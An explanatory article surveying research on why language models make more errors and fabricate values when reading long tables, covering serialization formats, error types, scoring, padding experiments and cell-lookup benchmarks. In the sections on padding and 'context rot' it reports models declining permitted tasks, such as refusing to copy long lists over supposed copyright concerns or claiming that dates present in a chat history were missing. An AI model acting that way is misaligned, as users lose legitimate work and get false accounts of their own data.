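# How Input Length Affects Errors and Hallucination When Language Models Read Large Tables

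## How a table reaches a language model and how its errors are counted

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Companies and researchers now give these models a lot of tabular data, such as sales ledgers, lab results and database exports. The answers are often right when the table is short. With a long table, the models make more mistakes and occasionally report a figure that appears nowhere in the data. Long tables differ from short ones in several ways besides length, so it takes care to tell which difference causes the errors. When someone pastes in a table, the model receives text rather than a grid.

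### From grid to line

A model reads text in tokens, which are often words, parts of words, punctuation marks or a few digits. OpenAI estimates that a token of English prose is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, released in September 2026, accepts 1 million. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, so 1 million tokens would be about 2,500 pages.

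The model connects these tokens through a mechanism called attention. At each token, it assigns a weight to every earlier token and draws most on those with the largest weights. The weights add up to a fixed total, so extra rows leave less weight for the other tokens unless the model gives those rows almost none.

None of this machinery has rows or columns. Before the model can read a table, some piece of software has to serialize it, which means writing the two-dimensional grid as one line of text. Take three shops:

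| Store | Region | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | North | 412 |
| Birch | South | 421 |
| Cedar | North | 385 |

In CSV, commas separate the cells:

```
Store,Region,Sales
Alder,North,412
Birch,South,421
Cedar,North,385
```

Markdown uses vertical bars, plus a line of dashes under the header:

```
| Store | Region | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | North | 412 |
| Birch | South | 421 |
| Cedar | North | 385 |
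```

JSON attaches the column name to every single value:

```
[{"Store":"Alder","Region":"North","Sales":412},
{"Store":"Birch","Region":"South","Sales":421},
{"Store":"Cedar","Region":"North","Sales":385}]
```

(The line breaks are for human eyes. To the model a line break is one more character in the stream.)

The three versions hold the same data but are 66, 112 and 144 characters long. Counting each word, number and run of punctuation as one token gives roughly 23, 30 and 40 tokens. A real tokenizer would give somewhat different numbers. The rule of four characters per token is not very accurate here, because punctuation and digits take more tokens per character than prose does. *JTON* (2026), which proposes a more compact format, includes a small JSON example of 116 characters that takes about 42 tokens, or fewer than three characters per token.

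In *TQA-Bench*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote the same sets of related tables in four formats, counted the tokens at several sizes, and found that the gap between formats persists as the tables grow.

| Format | Three shops (estimate) | Qiu and colleagues, "8K" size | "64K" size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSV | 23 | 3,730 | 29,300 |
| Markdown | 30 | 5,400 | 41,700 |
| JSON | 40 | 5,750 | 45,400 |
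| HTML | n/a | 10,500 | 81,600 |

The benchmark's size labels are token budgets, and the actual input length can differ considerably. A result "at 8K" usually comes from a Markdown input of 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, but in HTML the same label means more than 10,000 tokens.

Much of the text that JSON adds to a table is repetition. Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *TABQAWORLD* that structure took up an average of 231 out of 469 tokens when their test tables were written in JSON, compared with 121 out of 417 in Markdown. The grid format in *JTON* writes the column names only once and uses 15–60% fewer tokens than compact JSON.

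JSON's repetition has a benefit, though, because it keeps each column name right in front of its value however long the table gets. In CSV and Markdown the column names appear only once, at the top, so each new row is further from them. *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this layout formally as a header followed by the rows, which gives m(n + 1) cells for a table with m columns and n rows. A value in row i therefore comes exactly m × i cells after its column name. Cedar's 385, for example, is nine cells after "Sales". In a table of ten columns, the last value of row 1,000 is 10,000 cells from its header. That is about 52,000 tokens at 5.2 tokens per cell, the average in the data that Xie and colleagues collected.

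Writing the table as a single line also separates each cell from the cells above and below it. In the table, 421 is directly below 412, but in the line it comes three cells later, and in a fifty-column table it would come fifty cells later. Kwok and colleagues attribute errors in reading rows and columns to this separation.

Distance alone need not stop a model from relating cells in the same column, because they appear at regular intervals, once every m cells in a table with m columns. Xie and colleagues prove that if each column has its own distinct distribution of values, the statistical dependence between two cells of a column stays the same however many rows separate them. They assume that in ordinary prose, dependence between words fades with roughly the square root of distance, and they take this contrast as a reason to train models on tables. The proof shows that the pattern is there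 to learn, but it doesn't show that a given model has learned it. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark of questions that models answer by searching a collection of documents, found generally modest differences in accuracy between the HTML and Markdown formats, and these differences varied by model.

### Five ways to misread three shops

Even nine cells leave room for quite different mistakes.

| Error | Question | Model's answer | What went wrong |
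|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | What did Elm sell? | 398 | There is no shop called Elm |
| Misquoted value | What did Alder sell? | 402 | The cell holds 412 |
| Omitted row | Which shops are in the North? | Alder | Cedar is missing |
| Row or column mix-up | What did Cedar sell? | 421 | That is Birch's figure |
| Wrong arithmetic | What did the North sell in total? | 412 + 385 = 787 | The sum is 797 |

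The classes have distinct definitions, but someone who sees only a model's final answer often can't tell which error occurred. If a model gives Alder's sales as 421, it may have swapped two digits or read Birch's row, and either error would produce that answer. If it gives the northern total as 412, it probably skipped Cedar and added the remaining figures correctly. A fix for one class of error won't necessarily help with another.

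Writers differ on which of these count as "hallucination". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) says the field has no agreed definition and proposes that output is hallucinated if it is inconsistent with the model's input (intrinsic hallucination) or with its training data (extrinsic hallucination). It treats truth about the world separately, as factuality. In one of its examples, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A model that reads it and answers "Paris" has hallucinated, although Paris is correct. By the same standard, 402 is a hallucination even if Alder did sell 402 and the ledger has a typo.

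Elm is harder to classify under this scheme. The table does not support the figure of 398, which matches Bang and colleagues' description of an intrinsic hallucination. But the table does not refute the figure either, so it also matches their description of an extrinsic hallucination, which the input can neither support nor refute.

Other authors draw the line elsewhere:

- Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, keeps fabrication separate from other wrong answers and leaves mistakes in counting and summing out of hallucination altogether, on the grounds that they mix missed documents, bad computation and limits of working memory.
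- Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, speak of "errors or hallucinations" in locating and citing data and group them as data referencing errors. These are either incorrect citations (a wrong value, a confused row or column, invented content) or omissions of values the answer needs.
- *Better Think with Tables* (2024) uses the word loosely, for lists of footballers that include the wrong players or leave out the right ones.
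- Kwok and colleagues apply it to a case where they asked GPT-5.4 to predict a table of names and counts after sorting. The model put the names in the right order and then gave every one of them a count of 1.

Fabrication fits the word "hallucination" best, and wrong arithmetic fits it least. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the many overlapping classification schemes as a sign that researchers are still working out their categories. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures. Two "hallucination rates" may therefore measure different things.

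### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, but a model can be marked correct without having calculated the right answer. Qiu and colleagues use multiple-choice questions, and for numerical answers they make the three wrong options by multiplying the right one by 0.25, 2 and 3. For the northern total, a model would choose between 797, 199.25, 1,594 and 2,391. A model that had calculated 787 would presumably still pick 797 and get full marks, and one that guessed at random would be right a quarter of the time.

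Exact match is much stricter and counts an answer only if its text equals the reference answer, so 787 fails, and so does "797 units" unless the scorer strips the extra word.

For questions that ask for a list, all-or-nothing scoring throws away information, and researchers often use F1 instead. It combines precision, the share of the listed items that belong there, with recall, the share of the correct items that the model listed:

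F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When a model is asked for the northern shops, the correct answer is Alder and Cedar. If it answers "Alder, Birch, Cedar", its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (5/3) = 0.8. If it answers only "Alder", its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2, so its F1 is about 0.67. Both answers score zero on exact match. *Better Think with Tables* uses F1 for retrieving rows, accuracy for sums and other single answers, and absolute difference from the true value for counts, so answering 49 when the true count is 50 is a smaller error than answering 20.

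Measuring the fabrication rate requires questions that have no answer in the input. Roig asks about things that appear nowhere in the documents and about optional details that a particular document lacks, then counts how often the model gets these questions wrong. If a model invents answers to 12 of 200 such questions, its fabrication rate is 6%. The rate excludes ordinary questions, so it does not mean that 6% of everything the model writes is invented. A model could also score 0% by refusing to answer anything, so the rate should be reported alongside a score on questions that do have answers.

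### Longer is also harder

If the shop table grows from three rows to 3,000, the CSV grows from about 23 tokens to about 18,000. There are only 900 whole numbers from 100 to 999, so if sales stay in that range, many figures must repeat, and similar ones such as 412 and 421 become common. The answers to some questions also depend on more cells. "What did Alder sell?" still depends on one cell, but if two-thirds of the shops are still in the North, the northern total now depends on 2,000 sales figures instead of two.

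This last change can sharply lower a score by itself. Suppose a model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading each relevant row, however long the table is, and always adds correctly. If it has to add up two rows, it reads both correctly 99.8% of the time. If it has to add up 2,000, it reads them all correctly only about 13.5% of the time (0.999 to the power of 2,000), even though it is no more likely to misread any single row.

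Real benchmarks have this problem too. Qiu and colleagues lengthen their inputs by sampling more rows, from an average of about 40 per table at the smallest size to 310 at the largest. This is a realistic way for a table to grow, but it increases the number of tokens, the number of similar entries and the number of rows that go into each total at the same time. A lower overall score at 64K would therefore be expected even if length itself were harmless.

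Differences in task difficulty can also make short tables look harder to read than longer ones. Kwok and colleagues sorted their results by table size and found surprisingly low accuracy on the smallest tables, those of 41 to 263 tokens. In Markdown, the model scored 58.3% on these, against 76.9% on the next size up and 68.9% on tables of 817 to 1,695 tokens. This is not good evidence that extra length helps, because the smallest group contained a large share of questions from MMTU, a collection of demanding table tasks that often called for dense calculation on a few cells. The model scored 20% on those questions and 81% on the small tables from WikiTableQuestions, an older set built on Wikipedia. Accuracy did drop to 47.0% in the group with the longest tables, but that group runs from 1,720 to 94,774 tokens, so the result gives little indication of the length at which accuracy starts to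 fall.

To attribute errors to length, an experimenter has to keep the question and its evidence (the part of the input that determines the answer) fixed and add only material the answer doesn't need. To test the effect of similar rows, the experimenter would keep the token count fixed and vary how closely the other rows resemble the correct one.

The older needle-in-a-haystack test does keep the work constant. It hides one out-of-place fact in a long text and asks the model to find it. Strong models eventually passed it almost perfectly, but a fact that resembles nothing around it is much easier to spot than one sales figure among 3,000. *NEEDLEINATABLE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to tables by treating every cell as a needle, so the model has to find its target among similar cells.

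## Padding a solved problem with irrelevant or blank text

A model that passes the needle test may still fail to use the fact it has found. *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024) padded problems with extra text and found that reasoning scores drop at lengths far below the advertised limit. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues put filler in the middle of problems that models could already solve, without changing the wording, and also checked whether the model could still read the problem.

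### One problem, pulled apart

Every input had the same layout: evidence, then filler, then question. The evidence sat in one block at the very start, where models find things most easily. The problems came from four tasks:

- VarSum gives the values of 50 integer variables and asks for the sum of three of them.
- GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. The evidence includes worked steps as well as the problem, so much of the reasoning is already there.
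- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The four options come after the filler.
- HumanEval asks for a short computer program that fits a description.

VarSum is the nearest of these to a table, since it amounts to fifty names with a number beside each.

To check retrieval, the experimenters asked the model in a separate run to copy out the evidence and the question word for word. Any difference from the original counted as a failure. They tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, which has a context window of 128,000 tokens, and Mistral-7B, which has one of 32,000.

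With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as filler, Llama copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, the same share as with no filler. Its accuracy on those problems still fell from 63.2% to 39.0%, on a test where guessing scores about 25%. On VarSum, its accuracy fell from 96% to 37% with only 7,500 tokens of essays, while its copying score fell from 100% to 92%.

"Perfect retrieval" is too generous a description of some of the other results. On GSM8K, Llama's copying score fell by 10.1 points at 30,000 tokens and its accuracy by 12.3, so failures to read the problem could explain most of the loss. Mistral's copying score on MMLU fell by 28.9 points at the same length, which is more than its accuracy fell. (By then the filler took up nearly all of Mistral's window.)

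The copying run also tests a different skill from the one the graded run needs. A model can copy fifty variables in order by repeating whatever comes next. To add three of them, it has to pick their values out of the list, and it may pick a wrong one even if it can copy the whole list correctly. The copying run therefore shows that the evidence is still readable, but it doesn't rule out a misreading in the graded run.

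### Essays, blanks and a mask

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. They then masked the filler so that the model could use only the evidence and the question, though the question's position number was still thousands of places after the evidence. In a fourth arrangement, they put the blanks first, so that the evidence and the question were next to each other at the end.

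These are Llama's changes in percentage points with 7,500 and then 30,000 tokens of filler:

| Task | Score with no filler | Essays | Blanks | Masked filler | Blanks before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | 96–97% | −59 / −85 | −8 / −48 | −35 / −50 | −8 / −20 |
| GSM8K | 86–88% | −5 / −12 | −5 / −7 | −3 / −20 | −6 / −7 |
| MMLU | 63% | −21 / −24 | −16 / −20 | −16 / −21 | −12 / −19 |
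| HumanEval | 57% | −20 / −48 | −12 / −32 | −22 / −50 | −8 / −18 |

Every cell is negative, which is the basis for the claim that length alone does harm. Mistral's scores also fall at 30,000 tokens. Its HumanEval score drops from 34.8% to zero with essays, and its losses with the blanks in front range from 8 to 17 points.

But the size of the loss depends heavily on the filler. At 7,500 tokens on VarSum, essays lowered Llama's score by 59 points, while the same length of blank text lowered it by 8. The number of tokens alone can't explain the other 51 points. On MMLU the choice of filler matters much less, so the evidence that length alone lowers scores is stronger there.

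The individual numbers are rough, because the team ran each experiment once. Mistral's GSM8K score with no filler is 70.6% in one set of runs and 64.2% in another. Llama's masked loss on VarSum is 48 points at 22,500 tokens, 70 at 26,250 and 50 at 30,000. Differences of five or ten points between neighbouring cells may be due to chance.

### Is blank space really neutral?

The masked condition looks like the cleanest evidence because it leaves nothing to distract the model. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) reproduced the effect on 1,000 MMLU questions with two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens, so the effect isn't limited to one model family.

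Liu then tested masking on a simpler task. The model had to report the code from one sentence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", surrounded by random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. At about 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 96–99% right with the filler visible and 48–54% with it masked. If input length caused the errors, masking the filler should not have lowered accuracy.

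This is less surprising given how Liu made the masked MMLU inputs. Liu deleted the filler and skipped the position numbers ahead, and confirmed on Llama that this gives the same result as a mask. A masked input is therefore a short text with a huge jump in its position numbers. Such a jump never occurs in training, so the masked input may be a poor substitute for a long one.

Blank filler can also lower accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU with no filler. At about 4,000 tokens, it scored 57.5% with visible filler and 36.0% with blanks. Thousands of consecutive spaces apparently disrupt this model badly, though Llama did better with blanks than with essays.

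This weakens Du and colleagues' claim but does not refute it. Liu's retrieval task needs no reasoning, the models tested on it have at most 3 billion parameters, and the MMLU test with visible filler stops at about 4,000 tokens. None of these controls would detect a loss that appears only when a model has to reason at 30,000 tokens.

### Recite, then solve

If the extra tokens reduce accuracy, removing them should help. Du and colleagues do this by splitting the task into two prompts. In the first, the model reads the whole input and copies out the parts relevant to the question. In the second, it solves the problem given only the question and the copied text.

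On GSM8K with essay filler, Mistral scored 35.5% at 26,250 tokens when it answered directly and 66.7% when it recited first, a gain of 31.2 points. Reciting also raised its score without filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so perhaps five or six points of the gain are unrelated to length.

The team also tested the remedy on a stronger model, GPT-4o, using two question-answering tasks from RULER, an established long-input benchmark. The gains were small, with the largest being 4 points, from 68.4% to 72.4%, on the harder task at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, where the remedy should help most, it added 2.2 points on that task and nothing on the other.

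The method also depends on the model copying the right evidence. The team left the small open models out of the RULER results because they failed to retrieve the right passages and so scored lower than with direct answering. With a table, reciting suits lookup questions, where the evidence is a row or two, but works badly for totals. To add up the northern sales of 3,000 shops, the model would have to copy about 2,000 rows, making the second prompt nearly as long as the first.

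### How much carries over to stronger models

GPT-4o's small gain suggests it had less to recover. Du and colleagues also gave three commercial models the version with blanks between evidence and question, and the results look very different from Llama's. These are the scores with no filler and with 30,000 tokens of blanks:

| Model | VarSum | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 → 100 | 87.8 → 80.8 | 82.4 → 81.4 | 68.3 → 65.2 |
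| Gemini 2.0 | 100 → 100 | 83.2 → 89.4 | 81.9 → 78.0 | 86.0 → 84.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | unclear | 95.3 → 89.3 | 82.2 → 14.6 | 90.2 → 85.4 |

Llama lost 48 points on VarSum, while GPT-4o and Gemini lost none. Gemini improved on GSM8K. Most of the other losses are between 1 and 7 points.

The Claude model appears as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the preprint's text but as Claude 3.5 in its table. Its row in the table also has identical figures for VarSum and HumanEval, so one set is probably a copying mistake. The figures fit HumanEval, which has 164 problems (148 correct gives 90.2%), but not VarSum, where every other score in the paper is a whole percentage.

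Claude's drop on MMLU, to 14.6%, is the largest in the table. That score is well below what random guessing would earn, so ordinary errors are unlikely to explain it. Refusals to choose an option, or answers in a form the scorer couldn't read, would. In one example from Du and colleagues, a model given 25,000 blanks correctly calculates that x2 is 100, then responds that it doesn't have the value of x2 and ends without an answer.

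The team reported no copying scores for the commercial models because they sometimes refused to recite a long input. The title's claim of "perfect retrieval" is therefore based only on Llama and Mistral.

Newer models lose even less on average. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 gained 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and lost at most 0.9 points on any benchmark. GPT-5.4 lost at most 2.1. Llama-3.1-8B had lost 12 points on ordinary MMLU with 7,500 blanks in front. The two tests used different filler and questions, but the contrast is large enough to hold despite those differences.

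An average can hide large changes on individual questions. If filler lowers a model's chance of answering one question from 90% to 50% and raises its chance on another from 50% to 90%, the average stays the same. Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times with filler and 20 times without, then subtracted the differences they would expect from chance. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 26.2 points on the tenth of questions that suffered most, while GPT-5.5 lost 10.0. Among the GPT-5.4 answers that got worse on that benchmark, about 62% of the new errors were calculation mistakes, including miscounts and arithmetic errors. That should worry anyone who asks a model to total a column more than the flat average does. The changes were uncorrelated across models, so knowing which questions filler affects for one model doesn't help predict which it will affect for another.

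Much longer padding has also had little effect on average. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) includes a control that pads prompts of puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark with other, unsolved puzzles, lengthening them from about 99,000 tokens to about 790,000. GPT-5.5's score fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%, and neither drop was statistically significant over ten runs. However, because the shorter prompt was already so long, any loss that sets in during the first 99,000 tokens would lower both scores and would not show up in the difference between them.

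Padding still seems to lower strong models' accuracy, mainly on hard problems. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-27B writes out less reasoning when its prompt contains unrelated text. A few hundred extra tokens shortened the reasoning by 18% on average, and longer prompts halved it. On 30 olympiad-style maths problems, with 50 attempts at each, accuracy dropped mostly on the medium and hard ones.

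The effect in Du and colleagues' title is therefore a poor guide to a strong model's average score on questions it finds easy. The 59-point drop occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model. Padding an easy question with nonsense should now lower a strong model's average score by a point or two and make its individual answers somewhat less reliable.

### Eighteen models copy a list of apples

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which popularised the phrase "context rot", seems more pessimistic. It covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and finds that all of them get worse as the input grows. Chroma sells a database for selecting relevant passages to give a model, so it benefits if customers conclude that long inputs are unreliable. However, it published its code, so others can rerun the tests.

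In the simplest test, a model has to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it, such as one "apples" among many repeats of "apple". Chroma tested seven word pairs at twelve lengths from 25 to 10,000 words, varying the position of the different word, for 1,090 inputs per pair. It scored each output by the number of edits needed to turn it into the correct text, relative to length.

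Scores fell for every model as the list grew. Gemini models began to produce words that weren't in the input at around 500 to 750 words. At 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B stopped copying and wrote that it was "not in the mood" and might go to the beach. Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89% of the tasks, sometimes citing a possible copyright problem, and GPT-4.1 declined 2.55%, typically at about 2,500 words or more. Chroma excluded refusals from the scores and dropped GPT-3.5 Turbo because that model produced no output for 60.29% of the tasks.

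This test doesn't really isolate the effect of input length, because the output grows as fast as the input. As with totals over more and more rows, a small, constant risk of error at each step is enough to lower the score. Once a model goes wrong, everything after that point is likely to be wrong too. The test gives good reason for caution when asking a model to reproduce a long table, but it is much weaker evidence about asking it one question.

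Chroma's other tests require only short answers. In one, a sentence about the best writing advice from a college classmate is placed among essays or research papers, and the model has to report the advice. Even with the same question and sentence, accuracy fell as the surrounding text grew, and it fell faster when the question's wording was less similar to the sentence's. Adding one similar sentence that didn't answer the question, such as one about the best writing advice from a college professor, lowered accuracy further, and adding four lowered it more.

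A more realistic test used 306 questions about chat histories. Each model saw either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version, even with extended reasoning switched on. The full histories contain text that resembles the answer as well as irrelevant text, so the result is a good reason to trim the input but weak evidence about the effect of length alone. For the Claude models, much of the gap came from declining to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, said that the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting were missing from a history that contained both.

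### Same length, more information

Dettori, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Contexts Are Hard Contexts*, separated length from content more sharply by fixing the length at about 12,000 tokens and varying what they call lexical density, the rate at which a text introduces distinct information. They also controlled the position of the evidence. They compared three search tasks on open models of 9 to 685 billion parameters. Models that were nearly perfect on sparse text fell below 60% on dense text of the same length.

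The three tasks could differ in ways other than density, so the team also varied the density within each task and kept everything else the same. Making the text sparser generally brought the scores back up. This effect is much larger than any effect of padding on GPT-5.5, and it appears in a set of models with up to 685 billion parameters.

Other fixed-length experiments also find that misleading or similar filler lowers accuracy. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B-1M, a model built for inputs of a million tokens, did worse as more of the surrounding entries described the same attribute as the target. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) varied the share of misleading documents and found that the harm is far from proportional to that share. By Liu's account of that work, accuracy collapses by the time misleading documents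 make up a tenth of the total. In *Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2026), the filler closely resembles the evidence but can't affect the answer, and models already struggle at 128 sentences.

Adding relevant information can lower a model's score even when the input gets shorter. In *Holistic Reasoning with Long-Context LMs* (2024), which uses database-style questions about collections of text, GPT-4o scored 52.0% with 2,000 relevant tokens in an input of 64,000, and 45.3% with 8,000 relevant tokens in an input of 16,000. Part of the drop is because the model had four times as much relevant text to take into account.

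Almost nothing in a table is padding. At roughly six tokens per row, 12,000 tokens of the shop CSV would hold 2,000 shops, each with its own name and sales figure. The same length of essays or blank text contains far fewer facts that could be mistaken for the answer, so experiments with padding probably understate how hard a table of that length is. A model's advertised context window is an even worse guide to that difficulty.

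Rewriting a table from JSON to CSV removes the repeated column names, which makes the input shorter but also denser. The harm from density might cancel some of the benefit of a shorter input, and *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) suggests that this benefit is small anyway. In that study, models processed many separate items in one prompt. Adding a meaningless passage to each item raised the average length from 136 tokens to 326 but barely changed performance. If repeated column names are about as harmless as that passage, switching to CSV will lower the bill but have little effect on accuracy.

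The harm from other entries also depends on whether they concern the item being asked about. In Liu's code-finding task, sentences of the same form about different nouns did almost no harm in inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens. Accuracy stayed at 97–100% until another sentence gave the river a different code, then dropped to between 25% and 52%. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because nothing in the text marks one code as the right one, and even a perfect reader could only guess. A ledger with one row per shop avoids this conflict, but a ledger with one row per shop per month lists "Alder" twelve times a year with twelve different figures, so a question about Alder's sales has a single answer only if it names the month.

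## Finding a single cell as the table grows

Looking up one cell is about the simplest table task. It takes no arithmetic, and a larger table adds no steps unless the question identifies the cell by position instead of by name, in which case the model also has to count further.

### By number or by name

Wang and colleagues ask for cells in both ways. Here are the three shops again, numbered as their prompt requires, with the header as row 1:

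| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Store | Region | Sales |
| Row 2 | Alder | North | 412 |
| Row 3 | Birch | South | 421 |
| Row 4 | Cedar | North | 385 |

The questions "What is the value in row 3, column 3?" and "What did Birch sell?" have the same answer, 421. A model can answer the second by matching its words to the table, but it has to count rows and columns to answer the first. If it doesn't count the header as a row, it reads the value for Cedar and answers 385.

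To test size, the team cut Markdown tables to fixed dimensions, with 15 tables at each size, and asked for every cell by number. That made about 48,000 questions. These are the percentages correct:

| Model | 8×8 (64 cells) | 12×12 (144) | 16×16 (256) | 20×20 (400) | 24×24 (576) | 28×28 (784) | 32×32 (1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 54.1 | 51.2 |
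| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 65.4 | 54.9 | 44.9 | 28.4 | 17.8 | 29.9 | 28.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 51.2 | 45.2 | 43.9 | 14.6 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.2 | 33.4 | 30.9 | 24.2 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 32.1 | 24.4 | 20.6 | 13.8 | 10.0 | 12.1 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.4 | 19.0 | 15.9 | 12.8 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.9 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 3.8 |

None of these inputs is long. Xie and colleagues found an average of 5.2 tokens per cell in their data, so a 32×32 table has about 5,300 tokens, or 4% of what Llama-3.1-8B accepts. GPT-4o also missed half the cells in tables of only 64 cells, so size alone does not explain the errors.

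The ranking is also odd, because a 7-billion-parameter model trained for programming beat GPT-4o at every table size but one. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because code, like a table, relies on separators, and that the model may also have seen many Markdown tables in training. Training for longer inputs gave mixed results. The million-token version of Qwen2.5-7B beat the ordinary version at every table size, but the million-token version of GLM4-9B did worse at every size.

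Six of the seven models above did better at 28×28 than at 24×24. The most likely reason is that the 24×24 tables happened to be harder, since there were only 15 tables per size. The large tables may also be unusual. The benchmark's ordinary flat tables average fewer than seven columns, and a 32-column example from the team's training data has only 17 distinct columns, 15 of which are repeated. If the team widened the test tables in the same way, a model could count to the wrong column and still find the right value.

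### Is this a test of counting?

The main benchmark uses ordinary tables, and 80% of its prompts are under about 4,200 tokens. Scores there are much higher when the question names the cell:

| Model | By number | By name |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.9 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 68.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 35.4 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 | 65.7 |
| MiniCPM3-4B | 1.2 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5 | 47.6 |

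The scores by name are probably too low. GPT-4o wrote these questions and then answered each one several times, and the team kept only those where its answer matched the intended cell. Yet GPT-4o scored 68.3% on those questions in the actual test, so either its answers vary a lot between attempts or the scoring rejects some correct ones.

The team didn't run questions by name on the fixed-size tables, so GPT-4o's fall from 50.2% to 17.3% applies to finding cells by number, not by name.

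Asking for row 17, column 9 arguably tests counting more than table reading. Wang and colleagues argue that a reader who understands a table's structure can reach any cell by counting along its rows and columns, that people find this trivial, and that harder table tasks build on it. Their argument is only partly convincing, because a person counts along a visible grid while the model gets a line of text, and few people would ask for Birch's sales by row number. Counting does matter when a model has to edit a spreadsheet or write code that refers to columns by position.

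Some of the low scores seem to come more from differences in numbering than from failures to read the table. On tables with merged cells and multi-level headers, GPT-4o scored 1.5% by number in HTML and 81.1% by name. DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.4% by number on these tables in Markdown and 9.6% in HTML. A merged cell appears once in HTML but covers several places in the grid, so the model may well number the cells differently from the answer key. The gap between number and name remained when GPT-4o received tables as images, which keep the grid intact. It scored 18.4% by number and 68.3% by name.

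*TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the numbering rule matters. Its standard prompt tells the model to leave out the header and count from zero, the opposite of Wang and colleagues' rule on both points. On table images, including this rule in the prompt raised accuracy at finding the first cell by 83.8 points for GPT-5.2 and 94.8 points for Gemini-3-Flash. Many of the errors came from treating the header as the first row.

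Even with the rule stated, GPT-5.2 retrieved columns by number about 95% of the time but rows only 2–5% of the time, on tables that weren't especially long. Exact scoring makes these failures look more complete than they are, because a model that misses by one row gets the same zero as a model that can't read the table at all. With separate credit for each part of an answer, GPT-5.2's score on looking up cells rose by 42 points.

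### First row, last row

Wang and colleagues also measured how accuracy varied by position in the fixed-size tables. Models, including GPT-4o, were most accurate in the first and last rows and least accurate in between. They call this "lost-in-the-middle-table".

The "lost in the middle" effect is named after *Lost in the Middle* (2023), which placed the document containing an answer at different positions among other documents. In a separate test, models had to retrieve the value for a key in a long JSON file. As *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) recounts, accuracy was highest when the answer was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle, and no model in the study used every position equally well. Some preference for the end was already known, because researchers had found that older models relied mainly on recent text.

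The pattern had changed by 2024, when *HELMET* repeated the test with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, placing the target at six evenly spaced depths. Models generally did best when the target was near the end. Some, such as Llama-3, still did better when it was near the beginning, but in long inputs the middle was often better than the start. Placing the target first or last was decent advice in 2023, but placing it last is now safer for long inputs.

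Newer evidence from tables also points to an advantage for rows near the end. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026), three models had to identify faulty values that would affect an answer. The researchers reordered the rows without changing their contents or the correct answer. When the models inspected a table directly, they were more likely to find every relevant faulty row if those rows came late in the table or close together.

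This makes the map from Wang and colleagues harder to interpret. Counting errors alone could produce the same pattern, because the first row needs almost no counting and the last is easy to recognise, but a model can easily miscount by one in the middle. A map based on questions that identify cells by name would help separate the two explanations.

### Wide tables

Xing, He and colleagues (2025), in *MMTU*, ran a similar test on larger tables. They took 100 real tables with at least 50 rows and 50 columns and asked models for the value at a given row and column, repeating this at different positions. Models of GPT-4o's generation pass the original needle-in-a-haystack test, but in this test accuracy fell below 50% beyond about 25 columns.

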